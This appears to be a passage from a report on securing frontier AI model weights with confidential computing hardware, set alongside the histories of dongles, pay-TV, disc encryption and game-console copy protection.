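Attestation identifies the program, but an approved program with a bug could still leak the weights after receiving the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code and compile it independently, to confirm that the result matches the program on the server. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run an old version with a known flaw, and the key service would give it the key.

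Where the key service runs also affects who can decrypt the weights. The easiest option for a developer is the service its cloud operator provides, but then the operator could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. So could an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account. The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, if it can build one securely. It can also put the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this last arrangement. It is awkward to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage for a key.

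### How TDX and SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine

On an ordinary cloud server, the software that creates the virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this by putting a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The result is called a confidential virtual machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that software runs normally in it because the hardware provides the protection.

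*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The CPU gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine on the CPU chip encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back, so the memory modules hold this data only in encrypted form. The processor also controls which software can reach which parts of memory, so the hypervisor cannot simply request a decrypted copy. An earlier AMD design mainly kept memory secret, and SEV-SNP adds protection against tampering.

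According to Gu and colleagues, the designers assume an adversary who may be an outside attacker or a malicious cloud administrator, with remote or physical access to the server. The adversary may control the startup firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices, and may be able to read the server's memory. The designers do not try to stop the adversary from switching the machine off.

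Attached devices, such as network cards and disks, are also untrusted and cannot read the private memory. When the virtual machine needs to send them data, it encrypts the data and leaves it in a shared area. A disk can store the data encrypted, but a GPU has to compute with the decrypted weights, so the protection must extend to the GPU.

### How NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs

NVIDIA's approach grew out of copy protection. Its GPUs already had a protected region of memory that held a film's decrypted frames, and only a secure display engine could send them out. When confidential computing emerged, NVIDIA's engineers wondered whether they could use something similar for general computation. NVIDIA began with a partial version on an earlier generation of chips, which led to full support in Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and in its successor, Blackwell.

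NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. The GPU bases its attestation reports on the key and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

The driver, the program that controls the GPU, runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the driver and the GPU's firmware first agree on a session key, using a method that keeps the key secret even from someone who records the whole exchange. The driver then attests the GPU, which cannot run programs until this step is complete.

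To load a model, the driver encrypts the weights with a key derived from this session and copies them to a staging area that the host can read. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its own memory. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration. The driver and the GPU also count messages separately, so the GPU rejects any message that an attacker records and sends again. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link to a compatible CPU directly, which removes the need for a staging area.

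The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region (about 90 percent in an example from Gu and colleagues). A hardware barrier blocks the host from reading this region, and the part of the GPU that copies data out encrypts the data first. The GPU also disables debugging connections and performance counters, which might reveal what it is doing.

But the H100 does not encrypt the weights in this memory. The memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU's processor, so tapping the connection between them would require opening the package. The designers considered this impractical and relied on access controls alone. Because the data are readable, the GPU has to wipe them before another customer uses the GPU. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that data and models "remain cryptographically protected" throughout execution, which is misleading about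 the GPU's memory, where the weights are held most of the time.

| Where the weights are | How the system protects them |
|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption, with the key held by the key service |
| The virtual machine's private memory | Encryption by the CPU, plus access controls |
| The staging area | Encryption, although the host can read the area |
| The GPU's own memory (H100) | Access controls only |
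| Links between GPUs | None on Hopper; encryption on Blackwell |
| The processors, during calculation | Isolation only, since arithmetic needs the actual numbers |

Frontier models need many GPUs, so the security of the links between them matters. With NVIDIA's Hopper, a customer can assign all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, but the GPUs exchange data unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those exchanges, also for up to eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat called it the first platform to do this for a whole rack.

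Outsiders have had trouble checking the design because much of it is secret. Gu and colleagues pieced it together from patents, talks and the one part of the software NVIDIA publishes. Their sources conflicted on which component of the GPU produces the attestation report. When they tested the barrier on the H100, it worked largely as NVIDIA described. The share of readable positions in the GPU's control area that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 percent in normal mode to 0.02 percent in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 positions whose purpose they could not determine, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them. They also found that messages between the driver and GPU had encrypted contents but readable headers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a conference presentation on the same technology, calls it a "major step forward" that "secures bulk data, but not always the context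 around it".

### What NVIDIA offers model owners

NVIDIA's 2026 reference design is meant to let developers run frontier and proprietary models in buildings that their customers control. NVIDIA argues that companies currently have to compromise. Using a model over the internet keeps the developer's weights secret but requires the customer to send out its data. Customers who download an open model can keep their data in-house, but anyone can get the weights. NVIDIA says that with confidential computing, the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" even on the customer's premises.

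Under this design, the customer decides what data go in and where the answers go. The platform operator, which may be the customer's own IT department, keeps the servers running but never gets the decrypted weights or their key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design stops administrators from reading the protected memory, copying unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching debugging tools.

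Hardware that encrypts memory helps against many kinds of attack. An intruder who takes over a cloud operator's management software can normally read the memory of every virtual machine that software controls. If the protection works, the intruder finds only encrypted data and would have to find a flaw in the hardware or the approved program, or send someone to the building. A spy in the building is exposed to cameras and guards and has to work without the developer noticing.

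Confidential computing slows the hardware only slightly. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of the performance the same hardware achieves without it. The company tested one model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with two input lengths and seven levels of load. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, with an average of a little under 4 percent over the fourteen tests. The average drop was about 4.9 percent for short inputs and 2.8 percent for long ones. NVIDIA attributes the difference to an extra delay on each job sent to the GPU, which matters more when the jobs are small. These figures are for running a model and do not show how much protection would slow training.

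Companies are interested in confidential computing but are still early in adopting it. VentureBeat reported a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. It found that 18 percent of the organisations surveyed used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were running pilots. It also found that 84 percent had difficulty validating attestations, the step that determines who gets the key.

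NVIDIA has a different arrangement for AI labs that run their own dedicated servers in someone else's building. It treats the lab's own administrators as trusted, but not the building's owner. This may protect weights from a cloud operator, but it does not address a dishonest employee of the lab.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hiding the weights of models with dangerous capabilities even from the company that trained them, either by training the models in a protected area or by destroying all unencrypted copies once training ends. They leave the design of a protected training system to others and don't address the security of the links between accelerators, which any large training run depends on.

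### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

Much of the publicity for confidential AI concerns users' privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone and is designed to stop even Apple from reading them. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes similar services from Google and, for WhatsApp messages, from Meta. Cohere, an AI developer, promises in its *Security Model* that neither it nor its infrastructure provider can read customers' prompts or the model's answers.

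Apple owns both the servers and the models in Private Cloud Compute, so its success at hiding users' requests from itself would show little about whether a developer can hide weights from a machine's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting prompts and protecting weights as independent goals. The user's device checks the attestation when the goal is to protect prompts, and encrypts each prompt so that only the protected area can read it, while the developer's key service checks the attestation when the goal is to protect weights. A cloud operator could therefore read every prompt on a system that hid the weights from it.

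Weights are also a better target than prompts. An attacker who breaks into one server in a privacy system gets the requests that pass through it, but one who breaks into a server holding a frontier model gets the same weights that every other server holds, and can keep them. Protection that is good enough for prompts may therefore be too weak for weights, even on identical hardware. According to the forum post, private clouds will also make weights more secure, because the developer can keep them encrypted until they reach the protected area. That is possible, but a company that advertises privacy has not necessarily encrypted its weights this way.

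### What the vendors leave out

NVIDIA does not promise to stop every attack by the owner of a machine. Its documents also draw the line in different places.

| Document | What it aims to stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025 | Software attacks; replayed messages; basic physical attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks; denial of service |
| NVIDIA, architecture for confidential containers | Access by administrators and the host system | Most physical attacks; flaws in the application |
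| NVIDIA, threat model of the 2026 reference design | Administrators reading memory, disks or stored keys | Physical attack; side channels; a compromised key-release administrator; flawed or malicious model software |

Nertney and Mandakolathur use "basic physical attacks" to mean interposers, devices that an attacker places on a connection to record its traffic. Their stated goal is that interposers on the server's memory or on its link to the GPU "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA controls only part of this. The CPU encrypts the server's main memory, so meeting the goal also depends on Intel and AMD, and researchers have since used interposers to defeat their memory encryption.

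The 2026 reference design is more cautious, since it excludes all physical attacks and side channels (information leaks through timing, memory access or power use). These exclusions are easy to miss because NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, a page of the same design dated 1 June 2026, refers readers only to a list of software restrictions.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a cloud operator that wants protection from hackers and rogue administrators. It makes much less sense when the weights are in a customer's building. The container documentation promises "absolute IP protection from the host" and then advises keeping the servers in "physically secure datacenters". Physical security can keep out strangers, but it doesn't protect the developer from a customer who controls the building. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* nevertheless advertises protection "regardless of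 where the platform or workload is running".

Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more open about the risks. The ones they list as inherent in the technology include CPU and GPU flaws, side channels, physical access, and theft of attestation keys. An attacker with those keys could forge the reports that the key service relies on. Researchers have since extracted such keys from CPUs.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of success is more modest than the advertising. Under that definition, confidential computing should make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on what the data are worth. A $1 million attack would make little sense against a company's payroll file, but it would be cheap compared with training a frontier model.

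Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. But one of RAND's conditions is that the protected area must itself resist physical attacks. NVIDIA's reference design does not cover those attacks, so a developer that followed it would still have to meet this condition some other way.

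## What dongles, pay television and discs show about secrets in an adversary's hands

A developer that puts its model in a customer's building has to keep a secret inside a machine that the customer can open. Vendors of software, television and films had to do the same for decades, and their copy protection is usually called digital rights management (DRM). Felten says in the lecture slides *Digital Rights Management / DMCA Anti-Circumvention* that DRM differs from other security because it treats the device's owner as the adversary.

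### How DRM works

A vendor encrypts each film or song once, under a content key that is the same for every customer. It then sends each customer a licence that contains rules about what the player may do and a copy of the content key, encrypted under a key that belongs to that customer's player. The player recovers the content key, checks the rules and plays the work. The vendor therefore has to encrypt only the small content key, not the large file, separately for each customer. According to *Copyright and DRM*, Microsoft's media player worked this way and pay television had a similar structure.

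A disc player has to work without a network connection, so it can't obtain a licence online. The usual solution, described in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003), is to load every player in advance with all the keys it will ever need. The customer then has the encrypted work, the player's keys and, during playback, the decrypted work. Kocher and colleagues write that all the computing power in the world could not break one strongly encrypted message, but that products handle keys so carelessly that attackers rarely need to break the encryption. Someone can also copy the work without the keys by recording the screen, which engineers call the analogue hole.

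Confidential computing follows much the same plan, except that the key service checks the machine's software before releasing the key.

### Dongles

A dongle is a small device that a customer must attach to a computer before a program will run. Early microcomputers had no processor serial numbers, so vendors used dongles to tell one customer's machine from another's. The simplest dongles held only a serial number. With the most common kind, the program sent the dongle a number, and only a dongle with the right key could compute the correct reply. A few expensive ones carried out part of the program's calculation.

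Serial numbers and challenges both failed because the check was in a program on the customer's computer, and the customer could remove it. An attacker with a debugger (a tool for examining a running program), some skill and some time could make a copy that ran without the dongle. Hobbyists did this for sport and raced to publish unprotected versions after a product's launch. Even people with licences often used these versions, which were easier to back up and generally more reliable.

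Vendors couldn't repair the copies they had already sold, and dongles annoyed paying customers, especially when one dongle interfered with another. From the late 1980s, sellers of mass-market business software mostly gave up on technical protection and relied on lawsuits and lower prices. Makers of expensive products such as chip-design software moved to licence servers, which acted as one dongle for a whole company network. Their customers were large firms that needed technical support and did not want to be sued.

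Dongles that did part of the calculation were harder to remove because the program was incomplete without them. An attacker had to work out what the missing part did and rebuild it. Keeping a whole model on the developer's own servers is the most complete form of this approach.

### Pay-television cards

European satellite systems of the late 1980s, such as Videocrypt, divided the receiver into an expensive set-top box, which unscrambled the picture, and a cheap smart card, which held the keys. If somebody broke the card, the operator could post new cards to its subscribers and leave the boxes in place. The station broadcast a stream of control messages (ECMs), and every half-second or so the card combined several of them with a master key K:

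CW = MAC(K; ECM₁, ECM₂, ECM₃, ECM₄)

MAC is a calculation that requires the key. Its result, the control word, let the box unscramble the next moment of video.

All the boxes tuned to a programme needed the same control word, so some people recorded the words and posted them online. This was only a minor nuisance because few viewers had the equipment to use them. In 1995 Markus Kuhn showed how to reconstruct the picture without any keys, because video is highly redundant and the scrambling left much of that redundancy in place. Doing this in real time took a university supercomputer then, but five years later a PC was enough.

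The most damaging amateur attack on pay television began when someone bought a second-hand computer, recovered some deleted files and found one operator's complete subscriber-management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that did everything a real card did, except switch off when the operator ordered it to. A stronger card would not have prevented this leak, which is the closest parallel in the history of pay television to a theft of weights from a developer's own systems.

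Commercial pirates attacked the cards by probing their chips, and were selling clones within months of each new card. One of them, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky TV's card. By mid-1995, pirate cards were costing Sky 5 percent of its revenue. Operators did not want to replace the cards more than once a year, because each cost several dollars and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month.

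Between replacements, operators changed the system remotely. One of their most effective tricks was to send a message that the card ran as a small program. Engineers bought pirate cards, looked for any calculation that gave a different result on a genuine card, and made the control word depend on it. The genuine cards kept working and the clones stopped. Operators also learned to hide features in their products and activate them later.

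A system called Eurocrypt could efficiently cut off a single card. Each card had its own key, and the operator arranged the cards as the leaves of a binary tree with a group key at every branching point. Each card held only the group keys on the path from its leaf to the top. To cut off a card, the operator replaced every group key on its path and sent out the replacements, encrypted so that all the other cards could read them. With n cards, the path has about log₂ n steps and each step takes about two messages, so cutting off one card among ten million takes about 24 steps and fewer than fifty messages.

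The pay television operators eventually won. Card makers built secret algorithms into the circuits, so an attacker had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates instead of reading out a memory, and only a handful of laboratories could do that. The industry hired many of these laboratories as consultants and watched the others. It sued the main pirates or had them jailed. Sky placed a spy in Cary's sales office in Dublin, brought a private prosecution, and had detectives track Cary to New Zealand after he escaped from an open prison. Infiltration and legal action work against a business that has to sell to the public, but not against a spy service.

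### DVD encryption

DVD players had no replaceable card. Film studios would not release first-class films on DVD without copy protection, so the industry hurriedly added the Content Scramble System (CSS) before the 1996 launch. Any player with valid keys could decrypt any disc for its region. CSS used a secret cipher with 40-bit keys, which kept it within American export rules. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but the cipher was so poorly designed that the effective key length was 16 bits, or 65,536 values.

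In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, reverse-engineered CSS, the cipher used on DVDs, and wrote a decryption program called DeCSS. Linux users had good reason to want such a program, because the industry required player software to conceal its workings, which open-source software cannot do. They had to break CSS or do without DVDs.

CSS was supposed to let studios make new discs that a compromised manufacturer's keys would not open, but its poor cryptography let attackers get around this safeguard. Kocher and colleagues think that CSS would probably have failed anyway, because customers would not have tolerated new discs that didn't work in a major brand's players. The only real fix was to make all existing players obsolete. The studios went to court instead. Their injunctions made DeCSS more popular, and people printed it on T-shirts and put it into songs. A Norwegian court acquitted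 Johansen on appeal in 2003.

Player manufacturers had little reason to make their products secure. Customers liked players that ignored regional restrictions, so, according to *Copyright and DRM*, every vendor wanted "the second most insecure player on the market". Kocher's company stopped auditing players because vendors only wanted proof that theirs were not the worst. AI developers could have the same problem with hardware suppliers, who don't bear the loss when someone steals a model.

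### AACS and the contest over keys

AACS, the system for HD-DVD and Blu-ray, was designed to survive a break. It used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, but IEEE Spectrum predicted in 2005 that AACS would fail. Each hardware player had its own set of keys. CDRinfo quoted a spokesman for the licensing authority as saying that the authority could revoke one player's keys without affecting any others. After a revocation, studios encrypted new discs so that the revoked keys could not open them, but those keys still opened all the older discs.

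The authority first had to find out which player the attackers had broken. Freedom to Tinker, a blog on which Princeton researchers analysed the contest, described two methods. If an attacker ran a website that decrypted discs for visitors, the authority could submit fake disc data that only half of all players could open, see whether the site opened it, and repeat the test on the remaining candidates. In the simplest case, 24 tests would pick out one player from almost 17 million. If the attacker released whole films, the authority could use discs that carried eight slightly different versions of a few short scenes. Each player could decrypt only one version of each scene, so eight scenes would distinguish the same number of players.

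Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. ISE (2005), a security consultancy's review, had already warned that revocation is useless if attackers can avoid being traced, and judged AACS's method inadequate.

The first breaks came from software players on PCs. One popular program, WinDVD, left a film's key in memory after playing it, and by January 2007 websites claimed to list the keys for about fifty discs. Soon afterwards, analysts used software players to extract keys that could open every disc sold until then. The authority could not revoke these keys without cutting off honest customers who used the same programs, so it had the programs' publishers issue free updates with new keys, which took several months. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that programmers also had to restructure the software, because attackers could have repeated their earlier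 analysis if only the keys had changed.

Manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice before a revocation. The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Five days earlier, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others. Pay-television operators had held features in reserve in the same way.

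Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) modelled this contest mathematically. Suppose attackers break a new player every C days on average, and the value of protecting a disc declines exponentially, so that about 63 percent of it comes in the first L days. The studios then keep a share of approximately

C / (C + L)

of the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would have brought them. The formula is easiest to derive if attackers use every break immediately and the authority revokes the player at once. A new disc then stays protected for a random time T with a mean of C, and by the end of that time the studio has collected a share 1 − e^(−T/L). The average of this over all values of T is C / (C + L). If C is three weeks and L is twelve weeks, the studios keep 20 percent. The blog's guess was that C would be a matter of weeks and L of months. The ninety-day notice period made things worse for the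 studios than the formula suggests.

Sometimes the authority might do better not to revoke a key. An attacker whose key still works has a reason to keep it secret and release films slowly. Once the key is revoked, the attacker loses nothing by publishing it, and anyone can then decrypt all the older discs.

Kocher and colleagues had proposed a more flexible defence, in which each disc carries its own security program and a studio can respond to a new attack in its next release. Blu-ray's BD+ layer worked this way. According to Gizmodo, some BD+ updates lasted less than a week, though SlySoft expected one of them to take three months to break.

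The next version, AACS 2, came out with ultra-high-definition Blu-ray in 2015. The authority kept its specification secret and required PC players to run inside Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment. In 2017 a company began selling a tool for copying the discs, but TorrentFreak could not establish whether the tool had broken the encryption (*New “DeUHD” Tool Can Rip UHD Blu-Ray Discs*). Other copying software relied on leaked keys, according to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported that a revised version, AACS 2.1, prevented copying for about a month in 2018.

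The design of AACS 2 was not public until 2023, when Batori described it in a conference talk, *Full AACSess*, after using side channels to extract the keys from SGX. Secrecy and special hardware had hidden the design for about eight years, but pirates were copying the films after about two.

### The HDCP master key

HDCP encrypts video on the cable between two devices, such as a disc player and a television, and lets each check that the other has a licence. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that each device has a public key and a private key. When two devices connect, each combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same result, which they use to encrypt the video. This works only because a central authority generates all the private keys from one master key.

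Each HDCP device had its own key pair, but the keys were related by simple linear equations, so each additional pair revealed more about the master key. In 2001 Crosby and colleagues showed that anyone with a modest number of these pairs could reconstruct the master key.

Somebody posted the HDCP master key online in September 2010, and Intel confirmed to Dark Reading that it was genuine (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). Anyone who has the master key can create valid keys for new devices, and can decrypt the video between two existing devices after observing them connect. Revoking device keys doesn't help, because an attacker can always create new ones.

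Intel kept HDCP in use. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying that several hundred licensees would continue to use it and that the law provided remedies against anyone who sold devices to defeat it. Pirates also gained less from this leak than they had from DeCSS. HDCP required custom hardware, while anyone could run DeCSS on a PC, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010). The leak came nine years after the flaw was discovered, perhaps because attackers had little need for the key when there were easier ways to copy films.

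### Hiding a key in software

Software players have to hide their keys in code that an attacker can read. Programmers try to do this by obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does. In the 1990s Intel developed an obfuscation tool and paid a Cambridge team that included Anderson, who wrote *Copyright and DRM*, to attack a DVD player protected with it. The team got about halfway in a fortnight, and Intel boasted to its customers that Cambridge had failed to break it. Johansen later broke it in a month. Anderson concludes that surviving a fortnight's testing doesn't guarantee that a product will survive a longer attack. These failures led Intel towards hardware protection and eventually to SGX.

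In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscation method can work for every program. They required that an obfuscated program reveal nothing more than a person could learn by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. They then constructed a program for which this is impossible. In simplified form, it has two parts:

- The lock returns a secret value β if its input is another secret value α, and returns zero for anything else.
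- The tester takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Someone who sees only outputs has almost no chance of guessing α, so they can't tell the lock from a program that always returns zero. Someone who has the code can tell them apart by giving the lock to the tester, which returns a 1 however thoroughly both are scrambled.

This proof rules out a universal method, but hiding one particular program, such as a film player or a neural network, could still be possible. Barak and colleagues defined a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under this goal, if two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Garg and colleagues proposed the first general method for achieving this in 2013. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed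 one from assumptions that cryptographers considered well founded.

Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that an obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. It does not guarantee that a particular secret stays hidden, because if every such program reveals the secret, the obfuscated one does too.

These methods were also far too slow for a large model. They break a program into elementary logical steps and add heavy cryptography to each one. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token does roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, and each multiplication takes many logical steps.

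Even a fast obfuscation method would not prevent theft, because an obfuscated model is still a file that anyone can copy and run. Obfuscation might make it harder for the thief to retrain the model or remove its safety training. But the developer could only stop a copied model from running by withholding a necessary part of it, as vendors did with the more expensive dongles.

### What made some schemes last longer

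| Scheme | What the customer had | How long it held | How the owner responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongles | A program containing the check | Often a short time after release | Licence servers, lawsuits, lower prices |
| Pay-television cards | A card containing a master key | Months for each new card | New cards, remote changes, prosecutions |
| DVD (CSS) | A player with keys for every disc in its region | About three years | Lawsuits, since no repair was practical |
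| AACS | A player with revocable keys | Less than a year at first | Revocation and software updates |
| AACS 2 | A player with a secret design, inside SGX on PCs | About two years before copying tools appeared | Updated drives and a revised version |
| HDCP | A device with keys derived from one master key | Nine years after researchers published the flaw | Continued use and legal threats |

The periods in the table depend on how much people wanted to break each scheme as well as on its design, so they are only a rough guide to its strength. The attackers were also mostly hobbyists and small companies. The $105,000 Cary paid is about a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for a single OC3 operation and about a hundredth of the budget it assumes for an OC4 operation.

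The ability to change a system after a break, which engineers call renewability, made the clearest difference. Pay-television operators stayed in business through repeated breaks, while DVD encryption never recovered from its first. Speed also mattered, because responses to breaks of AACS took months and SlySoft was ready for them before they reached the shops. AI servers can be protected faster because they are usually online, so a key service can refuse to give a suspect machine any more keys within minutes. But this protects only the models that the developer has not yet sent to that machine. A studio that lost one film could still protect its future releases, but a developer may have only one model at the frontier.

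Separate keys for each device helped vendors trace a leak and cut off one player without harming other customers. This worked only when the keys were truly separate. HDCP's were not, and some software players shared keys between all their users. An AI developer can use separate keys to identify and exclude a compromised server.

The schemes that failed worst relied on a global secret, such as HDCP's master key or the keys on the pay-television operator's discarded computer. Designers can avoid a global key, but the weights themselves are a global secret because every server runs the same model.

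## What game consoles show about how long good engineering can hold

Console makers have probably spent more than anyone else on defending a machine against its owner. They sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, so they lose money when people play copied games or buy a console only to use it as a cheap computer. They also control the design of the whole machine, whereas film studios depended on many competing makers of disc players. Hackers still broke most consoles within a few years, but one console resisted them for more than twelve years.

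### The original Xbox

Microsoft launched the first Xbox in November 2001. It consisted mostly of standard PC parts, and Microsoft wanted it to run only approved software. When the console started, a 512-byte program hidden in one of its chips decrypted a loader. The loader decrypted and checked the operating system, which then checked each game. Every Xbox contained the same hidden program and key.

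The safest place for the hidden program was the main processor, but Microsoft was buying ordinary Intel processors, and a custom one would have cost far more. Microsoft put the program in a different chip, so the program and its key crossed the circuit board unencrypted whenever the console started. Microsoft's developers thought nobody could read such a fast connection, according to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005). Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, read it within about six months of the launch. He recounts in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) that the work took three weeks of spare time. Commercial equipment cost upwards of $25,000, but Huang made a board for about $50 and connected it to one left over from his thesis.

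The key was enough to take over the console. The hidden program was supposed to detect changes to the loader. Microsoft had planned to use a cipher in which one altered byte garbles everything after it, so the program only had to check the last few bytes. Late in the design, the engineers switched to a cipher without this property but kept the same check, which then detected almost nothing. They made a similar mistake with the processor. The console was supposed to halt if the check failed, and would have on the AMD processors in the early development machines, but Microsoft then switched to Intel processors, which kept running.

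Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished Xbox chips and made new ones with a different key and an extra check. The Xbox Linux Project, a group trying to run Linux on the console, extracted the new secrets two weeks after the revised machines appeared. The extra check used an algorithm that a standard textbook warned against using for that purpose. Microsoft decided a third version of the chip would be too expensive.

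The console's ordinary memory contained what looked like the hidden program, but it didn't work. Huang thought it was a decoy, "cleverly designed" to mislead people. Steil says it was an old version that Microsoft's software tools had left there by accident, and that Microsoft was lucky it wasn't the current one.

Many of the 17 mistakes Steil lists concern money or management. Interns worked on the security system, and apparently very few people reviewed it. The list also includes a leak of the complete Xbox source code, which had nothing to do with the console's hardware.

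### What Microsoft changed in the Xbox 360

Microsoft paid for a custom processor for the Xbox 360, which launched in November 2005. The boot ROM, the first code the console runs, was inside this processor, so nobody could read it from the circuit board. Each console also had its own key, and a small hypervisor decided what software could run. The processor encrypted the hypervisor's memory and checked it for tampering. It gave the memory used by games less protection, partly because the chip had too little room to store the fingerprints needed for checking.

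*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, traces most of the Xbox 360's problems to mistakes in implementing a much better design. The disc drives, which came from outside suppliers, were the weakest part. The processor couldn't examine a disc itself, so it relied on the drive to report whether the disc was genuine. About six months after the launch, hackers were altering the drives' software to accept copies. Microsoft released a series of revised drives, but one exposed its key through a connector, the next exposed its key through a different connector, and a later one had no protection.

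Hackers also found a bug in the hypervisor about a year after the launch, and Microsoft fixed it with an update. Hackers then turned to fault injection, or glitching, which means disturbing a chip's power or timing so that it skips or corrupts a step. They added a small chip that disturbed the processor just as it was comparing two fingerprints, so the processor accepted altered software as genuine.

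Microsoft added random delays and repeated the checks, but hackers found ways to put older software back on the consoles. Microsoft also removed some of the wiring the hackers relied on, but they reached the same signals elsewhere. Only the last version of the circuit board stopped the attack, perhaps because the processor now filtered out the disturbance. That version is widely considered secure against physical attack, but it did not protect the consoles Microsoft had already sold.

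### A key that never left Sony and a flaw in a ready-made chip

Huang had suggested a way to avoid hiding a key in the console. The maker signs its software with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the console checks the signature with a public key that anyone may read. The owner may still be able to read the software, but can't make the console accept software the maker hasn't signed. Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, relied on such signatures.

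At a hacker conference in December 2010, a group showed that Sony had made a mistake in producing the signatures for PlayStation 3 software. Each signature requires a new random number, but Sony had used the same number repeatedly. A signature gives one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. Two signatures that share a random number give two equations with the same two unknowns, so anyone can solve for the private key. The mistake let people install their own software and opened the way to piracy and cheating, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*. Sony could change some keys and add checks in updates, but existing consoles contained startup code that would always trust the exposed key.

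Sony's loss of its private signing key is the console case most similar to weights that stay on a developer's servers. Customers never had the key, but it leaked through the signatures that Sony sent out. A model's answers do not reveal its weights as directly.

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with a ready-made NVIDIA chip, the Tegra X1. In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM, which did not properly check the length of some data arriving through the USB port. Nintendo could not change the boot ROM in consoles it had sold, so it had to put corrected chips in new ones. The Xbox One was in its sixth year, and nobody had publicly broken its boot ROM, when Trent (2019) argued in *The Power of Physical Access* that attackers with almost no money would always defeat such protection "in the blink of an eye".

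### Tony Chen's ten games

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped to design the Xbox One with AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). It assumes that the console's owner is the attacker. Because the owner can connect anything to any pin on the circuit board, the console can't trust data from its flash memory, its hard disk or even its main memory. It can trust only the inside of the main chip.

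Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). It did not try to make the chip proof against every attack. An attacker can open a chip and probe its circuits, but the features on the Xbox One's chip were 28 nanometres across, and the equipment for working at that scale is expensive.

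The target makes sense for attacks that many people want to repeat. Suppose that developing an attack costs F, that applying it to each console costs c, and that N owners share the development cost. An owner who would save V by playing copied games has no reason to bother if

c + F/N > V

With millions of potential pirates, F/N is close to zero even if F is large. The maker therefore has to keep c high and ensure that breaking one console doesn't reveal something that makes the others easy to break.

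A separate security processor on the Xbox One's main chip handles the console's keys and never lets other parts of the chip read them, whereas on the Xbox 360, anyone who took over the main processor could get important secrets. Each key is available only during the start-up stage that needs it. Each layer of software is protected separately, and the keys change between versions. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk abstract, this prevents someone who breaks one version from using that break to decrypt later updates.

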